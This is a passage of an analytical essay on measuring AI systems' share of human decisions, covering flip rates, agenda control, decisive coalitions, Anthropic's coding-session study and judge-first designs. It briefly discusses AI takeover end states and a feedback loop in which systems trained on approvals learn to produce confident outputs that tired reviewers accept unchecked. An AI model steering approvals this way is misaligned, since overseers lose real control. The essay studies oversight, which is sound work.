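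A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, measures what such agents miss and reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents. "Anchoring index" is another name for pass-through, so if the listing price rises by £10,000, the agents' valuations rise by about £6,700.

People can also miss an AI's influence on their opinions. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants wrote essays on issues such as the death penalty while software suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. Most didn't notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

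Self-reports are sometimes useful. The students in Douer and Meyer's study rated how much they had contributed, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's predictions. These students had made 100 decisions with each of two aids, one better than the other, and learned after every decision whether they were right. They could also compare the red or green light with their own impression of the rectangle. An estate agent who values a house once, or a doctor who signs one draft, can't make these comparisons.

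An employer could still compare reviewers' own reports of how much the AI influences them with their team's flip rate, to learn whether they recognize that influence. Reviewers who know that they mostly follow the AI may ask for better proposals or more time. If the flip rate is 70 points but hardly anyone reports being influenced, most of the team will see no reason to ask for either.

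## How should authority be counted when the AI also shapes the options?

The metrics so far all start with something a person saw, such as a drafted order or a risk score. They therefore miss agenda control, which is the influence software has through the options it doesn't list and the cases it doesn't pass on.

A hospital menu change that involved no AI shows how large the effect of shaping options can be. The intensive care unit at Bristol Royal Infirmary had prescribing software with several menus for intravenous fluids, including a template of fluids to give when a clinician called for them. In April 2009 the unit removed starch, which supports a patient's circulation, from this template, though doctors could still prescribe it elsewhere in the software. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) reports that average starch use fell from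 480 ml per patient to 21 ml, a drop of 96%.

If an AI had compiled that template, a record of accepted and overridden proposals would not have shown the change. A doctor who picked another fluid from the shorter list would have appeared to choose freely, and a doctor who searched for starch would have appeared to place her own order.

The comparison covers one unit with no control group, and only about five months of the data come from before the change. Clinicians also already intended to use less starch, but it had stayed in regular use, so the menu probably explains most of the drop. The shorter menu apparently helped clinicians do what they already wanted, so agenda control can change nearly every outcome without working against the people it affects.

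The effect was smaller in an emergency department that shortened its list of frequently ordered tests, keeping basic urinalysis and removing the other urine tests. *Impact of order set design on urine culturing practices* reports that urine cultures fell by 46.6% after adjustment for existing trends (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 66.2%). Use of basic urinalysis did not change significantly.

### Cases that never reach a person

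Doctors in both hospitals knew that the missing options existed and could search for them, but a housing officer can't search for an applicant whose file never arrived.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a council for priority housing. An AI refuses 900 of them and forwards the other 100 files to an officer without recommending anything. She approves 40. The AI made no proposals for her to accept or override, so counting acceptances and overrides would give it no share in the decisions.

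The council can measure the effect of the screening by mixing a random 100 of the 900 refused files, unmarked, into the officer's ordinary work. If she approves 10 of them, she would have approved about 90 of the 900. The 40 approvals also depended on the screening, because the AI could have held those files back. In total, about 130 of the 1,000 outcomes, or 13%, depended on the screening.

That figure looks modest because the officer would have refused most applicants anyway. Of the 130 people she would have approved, the AI withheld 90 from her, or 69%. A council should report both numbers. It would also need more than 100 extra files, because with a sample that small, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 160 instead of the estimated 90. The calculation also assumes that she judges each applicant separately, which wouldn't hold if there were only 40 flats, since approving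 one more person would mean refusing someone else.

This test is easier to justify than swapping proposals, because its main drawback is the time it takes to read more files. The same approach works for menus. A hospital could include an option on a random selection of lists, then compare how often doctors order it when it is listed and when it isn't.

### Approving something far from what you want

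A person can also read a proposal carefully and approve it, even though she would have preferred something very different, because rejecting it would leave her with something worse. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this with a local referendum on public spending. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. Voters can approve or reject it but can't amend it, and nobody else can make a rival proposal. If voters reject it, a budget fixed by law takes effect. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

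Take a single voter who would ideally spend $10 million, and who dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. If the fallback is $4 million, rejecting the proposal leaves her $6 million short, so she will approve anything up to $6 million over. More generally, with an ideal of *v* and a lower fallback of *q*, the most she will approve is

*v* + (*v* − *q*) = 2*v* − *q*.

| Budget if she votes no | Largest budget she will approve | Distance from her ideal |
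|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| $8 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 |

With a fallback of zero, the setter can get twice the school funding the voter wants, which leaves the voter no better off than if the schools had received nothing. Once the fallback reaches the voter's ideal, the setter gains nothing from controlling the agenda.

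In the model, voters can even be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them, because this improves the fallback and weakens the threat. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one, as long as replacing it is worthwhile.

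Before 1987, an Oregon school district that lost its budget vote often fell back to a very low budget or to zero. From 1987 to 1990, it fell back to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval of large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

Suppose an AI drafts a ten-page report on a family for a social worker. If her only alternative is to write the report herself that evening, she may sign a draft that she would never have written. The comparison with the superintendent is weaker if she can edit the draft, since an edit is a counterproposal. It fits best when changing one part means redoing much of the rest, as in a large computer program. Unlike the superintendent, the AI may have no preference about the result. In that case, the model gives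 a limit on what the social worker would accept but doesn't predict what she will get.

A bad fallback can produce a high flip rate even when people review proposals carefully. A voter with a fallback of zero will approve a budget of $12 million or $18 million, whichever the setter proposes, however closely she reads it. An employer can test for this by improving the fallback in a random half of cases, for example by offering a second draft. If acceptance of the first draft drops from 95% to 60% in those cases, many people had been accepting it because they had no better alternative.

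### Who can decide without whom?

Another approach is to ask which groups have the power to decide. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. The central idea here is the *decisive coalition*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced (*Arrow's Decisive Coalitions*). *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains it as a set of voters who get their way whenever they all agree, so if every member ranks option *x* above option *y*, the whole group does too. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

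Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people can lose power. Humans may drop out of the decision ("disenfranchisement"), AIs may join the groups that decide ("enfranchisement"), or an AI may gain agenda control.

Suppose the housing office decides each application by majority vote of three officers, and the council gradually replaces them with AIs.

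| Panel | Minimal decisive coalitions | Can the AIs decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla | Ana + Ben, Ana + Carla, Ben + Carla | No |
| Ana, Ben and one AI | Ana + Ben, Ana + AI, Ben + AI | No |
| Ana and two AIs | Ana + first AI, Ana + second AI, both AIs | Yes |

The minimal coalitions have two members throughout, so the change shows up in their composition rather than their size. Humans fill all six places in these coalitions at first, then four, then two. Even this count understates the change if both AIs run on the same model and always agree. Ana's vote would then never affect the result, although she still belongs to two of the three minimal coalitions.

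The metrics work less well for the more common arrangement in which an AI proposes and Ana alone decides. By the rules, Ana is the only minimal coalition. Because the AI belongs to none, it is a "null player" in the vocabulary of *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025). The office would seem to be under complete human control even if Ana signed everything, because the metrics are again measuring formal authority. Basing the coalitions on behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because a coalition is either decisive or not. An AI that Ana follows in 88% of cases is classed as not decisive, the same as one she follows in 5%.

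If an AI controls the agenda by choosing which files reach the original panel of three officers, the first row of the table still describes the officers' vote correctly. The AI's power is visible only if the office treats the screening as part of the decision and analyses approvals and refusals separately. Approving an applicant then requires the AI and two officers, but either the AI alone or two officers can refuse the applicant.

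Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". This description also fits Ana deciding alone, or a jury that must be unanimous, whose only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. So whether the end state is alarming depends on who is in the coalition. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave an end state controlled by AIs: the AIs would have to give the power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be costly. These are plausible predictions about institutions, but they don't follow from the mathematics of coalitions.

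Decisiveness can also make a follower look like a leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the example of Zelig, a man with no opinions who adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, he and his neighbour always win. Zelig is a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, because the committee prefers whatever he prefers, but he is only following his neighbour. An AI that had learned to copy one of the officers would likewise always be on the winning side, and in practice that officer would have two votes.

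Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as military uses and critical infrastructure. This could prevent the situation in the table's third panel, where two AIs can outvote Ana, but it would not help where Ana has sole authority and signs everything. RAND also suggests tracking other signs, such as how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. Boudreaux's team is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

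### Who plans and who carries out the plan

A coding agent makes many choices that it never puts to the user, such as which file to change first. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) tries to count these choices too. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

An AI classifier read each session and listed every meaningful decision in it. It sorted them into *planning* decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and *execution* decisions (such as what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

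This improves on counting approvals because it includes choices that nobody asked the user to approve. But it attributes decisions without testing what they depended on. Suppose Claude recommends storing some records in a database, and the user replies "database, please". The classifier could reasonably credit the user, even if she would have agreed just as readily to a spreadsheet. In the trial with 50 analysts, a transcript would probably show many of them choosing a method that a coin flip had largely settled. Conversely, if a user's instructions are so detailed that only one sensible way to write the code remains, the classifier may credit Claude with a choice that the user had in effect already made.

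The classifier is also hard to check. When it labelled a session as creating or changing code, automatic records showed code changes more than 90% of the time. That supports its labels for the type of work, but not its labels for who made the decisions. Anthropic says its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, and that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

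People can hand over more work without handing over more control. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice. The classifier rated users as more expert partly because they gave precise directions and knew what to ask Claude to verify. An expert's instruction can therefore determine much of what Claude does in those 12 actions.

Combining the two percentages into one overall share would be a mistake, because the result would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. With 10 planning and 10 execution decisions, the average user would make 7 + 2 = 9 out of 20, or 45%. If the classifier split the same work into 90 execution decisions, the user would make 7 + 18 = 25 out of 100, or 25%, even though the user's control had not changed.

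### Weighting by stakes

A count also gives choosing a file name the same weight as running a command that deletes a customer database. The obvious correction is to weight each decision by importance, then divide the total weight of the decisions the AI settles by the total weight of all decisions.

Suppose an office makes 100 decisions in a month. Of these, 95 are routine and worth 1 point each, and 5 are serious and worth 100 points each. The AI settles 76 of the routine ones and 1 of the serious ones. By count, its share is 77%. By weight, it is

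(76 × 1 + 1 × 100)/(95 × 1 + 5 × 100) = 176/595 ≈ 30%.

An AI that settled 20 routine decisions and 4 serious ones would have a share of only 24% by count but 71% by weight.

The choice of weights largely determines the answer. This is the first AI's share for different values of a serious decision:

| Weight of a serious decision | AI's share by weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 30% |
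| 1,000 | 21% |

People will disagree about which weights to use. A council might rank decisions by cost, while a family that was refused a flat would rank them by their effect on the family. The office should at least fix the weights before it sees the results, or it could choose the ones that make its AI's share of authority look small.

Weighting also makes the estimate less stable. If the AI had settled two serious decisions instead of one, its weighted share would have been 46% instead of 30%. I would report the two shares separately, 80% of routine decisions and 20% of serious ones, and add a weighted total only if somebody needs a single number.

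A decision's weight should reflect how much the options differ rather than how important the case is. Even when a patient is critically ill, choosing between two equivalent brands of a drug makes little difference. Experimenters can seldom swap proposals when much depends on the choice, so the decisions with the greatest weight will often have no measured flip rate.

### Many organisations, one model

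Even a carefully weighted share describes only one organisation. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that a few models may come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. It points out that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but may have no such check on an AI and may not know why it acted as it did. This argument is about where the technology is heading and isn't based on measurements, but simple arithmetic shows why measuring each organisation separately isn't enough.

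Imagine 100 councils, each choosing between two defensible housing policies, A and B. Each council has a 75% chance of choosing A if its AI proposes A and a 25% chance if its AI proposes B, so the flip rate is 50 points. If the AIs are unrelated and each is equally likely to propose either policy, usually between 40 and 60 councils will choose A. If all the councils use one model that makes the same proposal everywhere, about 75 will choose A, or about 25 will. In both cases the AI's share is 50% in every council, assuming no council rejects a policy because the AI proposed it, but in the second case one model has swung the national result.

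The effect on an individual can be larger still when the AI controls who gets considered. Suppose somebody applies for ten jobs, and each employer's AI has a 20% chance of putting her through to a human. If the ten screenings are independent, she has an 89% chance of reaching at least one person. If all ten employers use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, her chance is 20%. Each employer would see one applicant in five get through in either case. Her real chance would presumably fall between the two, since employers look for different things and give the model different instructions.

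Consistent preferences, like those of the analysts' agent, make this a practical worry. But people's decisions are correlated too. Doctors learn from the same guidelines, and recruiters copy each other's criteria. To measure how much a shared model adds to this correlation, researchers could give the same test files to organisations that use the same model and to others that don't, and compare how often the decisions agree within each group.

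With a shared model, a vendor can also correct or introduce a mistake everywhere at once. If 40 of the 100 councils use the same model and an update switches its proposal from B to A, a flip rate of 50 points means about 20 of them will change policy. Each of those councils would have a record of its own officials approving the change, but not of about 19 others doing the same.

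## What can make a measured share wrong?

Swapping proposals at random keeps an experiment from counting baseline agreement as deference, and comparing teams can reveal some of the people who defy the proposal. Even so, a correctly measured share can mean less than it seems to, and the experiment itself or the passage of time can change the share.

### Following when it costs nothing

A doctor who doesn't mind whether a course of antibiotics lasts five or seven days may sign whichever length the software proposes. Her orders count towards the AI's share because they depend on the proposal. But they don't show that the software could influence her decisions on anything she cares about.

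Political scientists' definitions of power differ on this case. Robert Dahl's definition, quoted in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured this as one probability minus another, like the flip rate, and made no exception for people who don't mind. Brian Barry set a higher standard, according to *power and luck* (2012). He separated "luck", the probability of getting what you want without trying, from "decisiveness", the increase in that probability if you try. These resemble baseline agreement and the flip rate, respectively. But for Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition he can overcome, and an indifferent doctor offers no opposition.

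A measured share can overstate the AI's influence when people are often indifferent between the options. Suppose a doctor is indifferent in 60 of 100 cases and always follows the AI's proposal in those. She has a preference in the other 40, and the AI can change her choice in 10 of them. The AI's share is 70%, but it can change her choice in only a quarter of the cases where she has a preference. Experiments are especially likely to give this inflated impression, because researchers can ethically swap one proposal for another only when both are defensible, and people are most often indifferent in those cases.

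A hospital can check whether doctors have a preference by adding a third button, "either is fine", and reporting those orders separately. Some doctors will press it just to save time. If those doctors nearly always choose seven days when they see no proposal, they probably do have a preference.

### An AI that has learned what people accept

An AI can also win acceptance by predicting what the person wants. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that proposes a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on what users accept and reject. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

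0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 old suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790. The acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 38%, but the number of accepted suggestions would barely change.

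A model that always predicted the user's own choice would have a 100% acceptance rate without changing any decisions. Political scientists had a similar problem when they used votes to rank 34 American senators by influence, because a senator who voted with the majority could look influential. Knowt's *Notes on The Concept of Power by Robert*, a student summary of Dahl's essay, calls this the "chameleon" problem.

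Anticipation inflates the acceptance rate, as any other baseline agreement does, and random swaps correct for it. But the swaps don't show where the proposal came from. If the software proposes seven days because the doctor has always prescribed seven, and she now signs without reading, the outcome depends on both the software and her earlier choices.

*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004) defines a player's power as how sensitive the outcome is to that player. Several players can have power over the same outcome, so their shares needn't add up to 100%. To measure the doctor's influence on the software's proposals, a hospital could replace her order history with another doctor's and count how many proposals change. If 40 out of 100 do, her past choices have a lot of influence, even if she follows nearly every proposal.

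Training on approvals could also increase the AI's influence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve anything that reads fluently, developers count those approvals as successes, and the system learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and don't show it happening in a deployed agent.

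Two sources suggest that acceptance is a poor training target. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), which used data from 535 programmers, found that rewarding acceptance can lead to worse suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

When acceptance rises, an employer can check whether the AI has become better at predicting people's choices by having some people decide without a proposal. If it has, baseline agreement rises too. If proposals have instead become more persuasive or easier to accept without scrutiny, baseline agreement stays the same and the flip rate rises.

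### When the easy cases disappear

Once an AI handles routine cases alone, the cases reviewers see are no longer typical. Suppose a housing office has 700 easy cases and 300 hard ones. Nobody defies the AI, and the outcome depends on its proposal in 20% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The office then lets the AI decide the easy cases without review.

| | All cases reviewed | Easy cases automated |
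|---|---|---|
| Easy cases that depend on the AI | 140 | 700 |
| Hard cases that depend on the AI | 180 | 180 |
| AI's share of all cases | 32% | 88% |
| Flip rate in the reviewed cases | 32 points | 60 points |

An experiment on the reviewed cases would understate the AI's share by 28 points. It would also make the staff look more deferential, though they treat the hard cases as before. The same error can make the AI's share appear to fall. If the office automates only the cases where staff already signed whatever they saw, the flip rate in the remaining cases drops, although the AI decides as many cases as before.

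The office can correct this error by sending a random sample of the automated cases to reviewers and weighting each type of case by its number in the whole caseload. It must still count the automated decisions as the AI's.

An AI that withholds suggestions creates a similar problem. Jackson and colleagues mention an earlier finding that Copilot showed nothing when a filter score was below 15%, probably because the programmer was unlikely to accept. A flip rate measured only on the suggestions shown will overstate the AI's share of all edits. The company should include in its total the occasions when the AI showed nothing, and show some of the withheld suggestions at random to see how people respond.

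### Reviewers who know about the study

People who know they are being studied may read more carefully, which would lower the flip rate and understate the AI's usual share. But if staff think management wants them to use the AI, they may accept more of its proposals during the study, which would overstate the share.

There is little direct evidence on reviewers of AI proposals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking how long people take, how often they override and whether they catch planted errors, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people try to hit a target on it. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer times her can leave each file open for an extra minute.

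Telling reviewers about an experiment, for example in a consent form that mentions swapped proposals, could plausibly also act as a warning and make them more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had been told about possible errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These are self-reports, which may differ from what participants caught.

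Researchers can use the log from before the study to check whether knowing about it changes how staff behave. If staff accepted 95% of the AI's ordinary proposals in the month before the announcement and 88% in the month after, it probably does. Telling randomly chosen teams about the study a month before the rest would rule out other causes, such as a harder batch of cases. Running the study for several months gives people time to return to their usual habits.

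### Swapped proposals that look wrong

A random proposal may be worse than the AI's real one in ways the experimenters didn't intend. Suppose the software drafts a note recommending seven days of antibiotics, and the experiment changes the order to five days but leaves the note unchanged. A doctor who spots the contradiction will correct the order, although she might have accepted five days if the note had matched.

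Flaws in the swapped orders cause extra overrides, which make the AI's share look too small. If doctors would follow 70% of sound alternatives, but a fifth of the swapped orders contain an obvious flaw that everybody corrects, doctors will follow only 56% of the swapped orders (0.8 × 70%). To prevent this, the hospital can have the software write a full draft for each option. Specialists who don't know which draft was the original can then rate both. If they prefer the original more often than expected by chance, the swapped drafts are not equivalent to the originals.

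### The effect of the label

The alternative should also appear to come from the same source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how much the apparent source matters with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a recommended mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI. The fair mark was 8 in the "harsh" version and 2 in the "lenient" one, which the teacher could work out from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

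In the harsh version, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark with the label "human" and 1.6 with the label "AI". The "AI" label therefore made teachers less likely to correct an AI that was too strict. In the lenient version, the distances were about 1.9 and 1.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the distance 22% larger in the harsh version. This is a difference of 0.30 points, estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Either difference is much smaller than the total error. The recommendation was 3 points too low, so a difference of 0.30 points means the AI label raised pass-through by about 0.1.

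The finding that the label matters only for harsh marks is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the 95% confidence interval for the lenient version (−0.63 to 0.41 points) includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh version. However, the effects did differ significantly in a model that combined both versions.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so a teacher who had left the mark at 5 may have rated the AI more highly to justify it. The correct answer was also unusually easy to find, and the marks affected no real student.

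An experiment that describes its swapped proposals as a colleague's could therefore underestimate an AI's influence in some cases and measure it correctly in others. The direction of the error will depend on the task. An employer should keep the wording and layout that people normally see, and randomise the label separately to find out what the label adds. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used a design that would suit this. They gave 372 Danish doctors written cases of urinary tract infection and a test result, presented either as an AI prediction or as an ordinary dipstick test of equal accuracy. The doctors decided both before and after seeing the result.

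### When people come to agree with the AI

Years of working with an AI can change what people would choose without it. For example, housing officers might accept 95% of an AI's proposals throughout those years but gradually adopt its views about who deserves priority.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Baseline agreement | 60% | 90% |
| Decisions the proposals changed | 35% | 5% |
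| Unwanted proposals that officers accepted | 88% | 50% |

The AI's measured effect has fallen from 35% of decisions to 5%, but the same families get flats as before. The AI has changed the officers' opinions, so it now changes fewer of their individual decisions. The drop could be mistaken for the officers taking back control.

The 5% estimates how many decisions would change if the council switched the AI off tomorrow. If the council wants to know how many would be different had it never bought the AI, the answer is still 35%, provided that officers without it would have stayed at 60% agreement.

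Swapping the proposals doesn't solve this problem, because a swap measures only the effect of today's proposal and misses the effect of the previous two years of proposals. Officers who now firmly hold the AI's views will override a swapped proposal, so the flip rate falls too. It stays high only if they have also stopped reading.

To measure the longer-term effect, the council needs to compare experienced users with officers who have never used the AI. If the unaided choices of officers who have never used it match its proposals 60% of the time, and those of experienced users match 90% of the time, the AI has probably changed 30% of the experienced users' decisions by changing their opinions. If the match rate among officers who have never used it has also risen to 90%, the cause is more likely something that affected everyone, such as new housing guidance.

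Baseline agreement would also rise if the AI had learned from the officers. To tell which of them changed, the council can keep 200 files from the first year, along with the AI's proposals and the officers' unaided answers. In the third year, it runs the same files through the current AI and has the officers judge them again without help. If the officers' new answers match the AI's old proposals 90% of the time, while the AI's new proposals match the officers' old answers only 60% of the time, the officers have come to agree with the AI. If the two figures are reversed, the AI has come to agree with the officers.

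None of this shows that the officers' new opinions are worse. The AI may have taught them to recognise urgent cases they used to miss, but the council can't learn that from an agreement rate either.

### Judgement that drifts by itself

People's unaided judgement may change even without an AI to imitate. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically a few weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper, and the researchers didn't know that the published idea would come up again. In the first version of the study, with 57 participants, the published idea's rating rose by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

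The revised version weakens this result. It includes all 63 participants without removing outliers, and the increase of 0.44 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Across eight ways of handling outliers, the increase ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points, and only some of the results were significant. The study also doesn't show that people absorbed an AI's views, because the repeated idea came from human researchers and the cause of any drift is unknown.

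The more reliable finding is that individual ratings are noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person's rating would have to change by about 3.1 points before we can be confident that their opinion changed. This noise matters for studies that compare a person's answers before and after seeing an AI's. If reviewers would change 10% of their answers on a second look even without the AI, counting every change as the AI's influence overstates that influence. The flip rate avoids this error because random changes affect both groups equally and cancel out on average.

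Drift is a bigger problem for a council that measures baseline agreement once and keeps using the old figure. The resulting share could be too high or too low, depending on which way opinions moved. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows why it is useful to repeat an unchanged item. After they tuned the AI to the first round of ratings, its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. The idea that hadn't changed rose by 0.44 points, so the higher scores for the new ideas were not evidence of progress.

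### Loss of skill

Baseline agreement, or how often a person's unaided decisions match the AI's, rises when the person absorbs the AI's views but can fall when they lose skill. If a doctor no longer recognises what the AI points out, her decisions will match its proposals less often when she works alone. Comparing her decisions with and without the AI then overstates what it has added, because her unaided decisions used to be better.

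Mitchell and colleagues gather evidence that using AI wears down the abilities a reviewer needs, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that as a system becomes able to do more, its operators lose skill and awareness, and so are least prepared to step in when it matters most. Their more recent evidence includes people who showed less brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model, and experienced programmers who assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do.

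That is a strong conclusion to draw from studies of such different activities. Someone who accepts a plan without checking it, for example, may still be able to check it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the most discussed evidence from actual work, which comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that experienced doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterward.

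Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of procedures with the AI. The AI adds 7.6 percentage points to their current unaided rate, but only 1.6 to their rate before they started using it.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The study followed only 19 of them, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the evidence a contested first signal, which seems fairer than treating the decline as established. An employer has enough reason to test for skill loss, but not to assume it.

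Loss of skill and convergence can also cancel each other out in the baseline. If absorbing the AI's views raises baseline agreement by 15 points and lost skill lowers it by 15, the baseline stays the same even though people's judgement has changed in both ways. The employer can distinguish the two effects by giving experienced users cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, and comparing their unaided mistakes with those of people who have never used it. Mistakes that match the AI's suggest that people have absorbed its views, while mistakes spread across all kinds of cases suggest lost skill.

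*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found a clear pattern of this kind. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells with help from a biased AI. They made errors on samples with a 40/60 mix, where the AI's advice misled them, and almost none on the others. Patterns in real cases are seldom this clear, so an employer would have to choose test cases where the AI's mistakes are distinctive enough to recognise.

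## Which designs give decisions back to people, and at what cost?

A hospital could cut the AI's share of its prescriptions to zero by switching the software off, but its doctors might then make more mistakes. A design that hands decisions back to people should therefore be judged on both whether it reduces the AI's share and whether it makes the decisions better or worse. Most experiments measured only the quality of the decisions, or used a proxy for the AI's share, such as how far people moved towards the AI's answer.

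### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known design makes people decide before they see the AI's proposal, so that the proposal isn't their starting point. If their decision differs from the proposal, they have a reason to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

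When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% across the other three designs. Those designs also raised the fraction who found the right ingredient on these questions from 8% to 27%. But accuracy across all questions was almost the same, at 56% and 57%. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that having people judge first works better than making them wait half a minute.

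The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the gain of 19 points there should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. It rose by only 1, which means people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. They apparently followed the AI less whether or not it deserved it. In general, if a design raises accuracy by *w* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *r* points when the AI is right, and the AI is right with probability *p*, the net change is

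(1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*.

If an AI is right 75% of the time, a design improves overall accuracy only if it gains more than three percentage points on the wrong proposals for every point it loses on the right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the design has to gain more than nineteen.

In Buçinca and colleagues' data, people who liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so asking staff which design they like would not be enough to choose one.

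*Who Goes First?* (2022) comes closer to measuring the AI's share of decisions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. The software showed its confidence in each finding and added a red flag at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses. At the 60% threshold, the probability that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second.

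The jump is roughly a flip rate for borderline findings if those on either side of the threshold were otherwise alike, which they may not have been. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, so the flags probably didn't cause all of their 11-point jump. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better measure of the effect of judging first.

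Judging first added little or no time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). With 19 people, these differences could be due to chance, but they follow the same pattern as the meal experiment. When an AI is right 94% of the time, a gain of 4 points on its mistakes doesn't make up for a loss of 2 points on the cases it gets right.

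### Doctors with a failing AI

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer should help most when the AI starts to fail, because they then have their own answers to fall back on. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. The AI was actually right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the display also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

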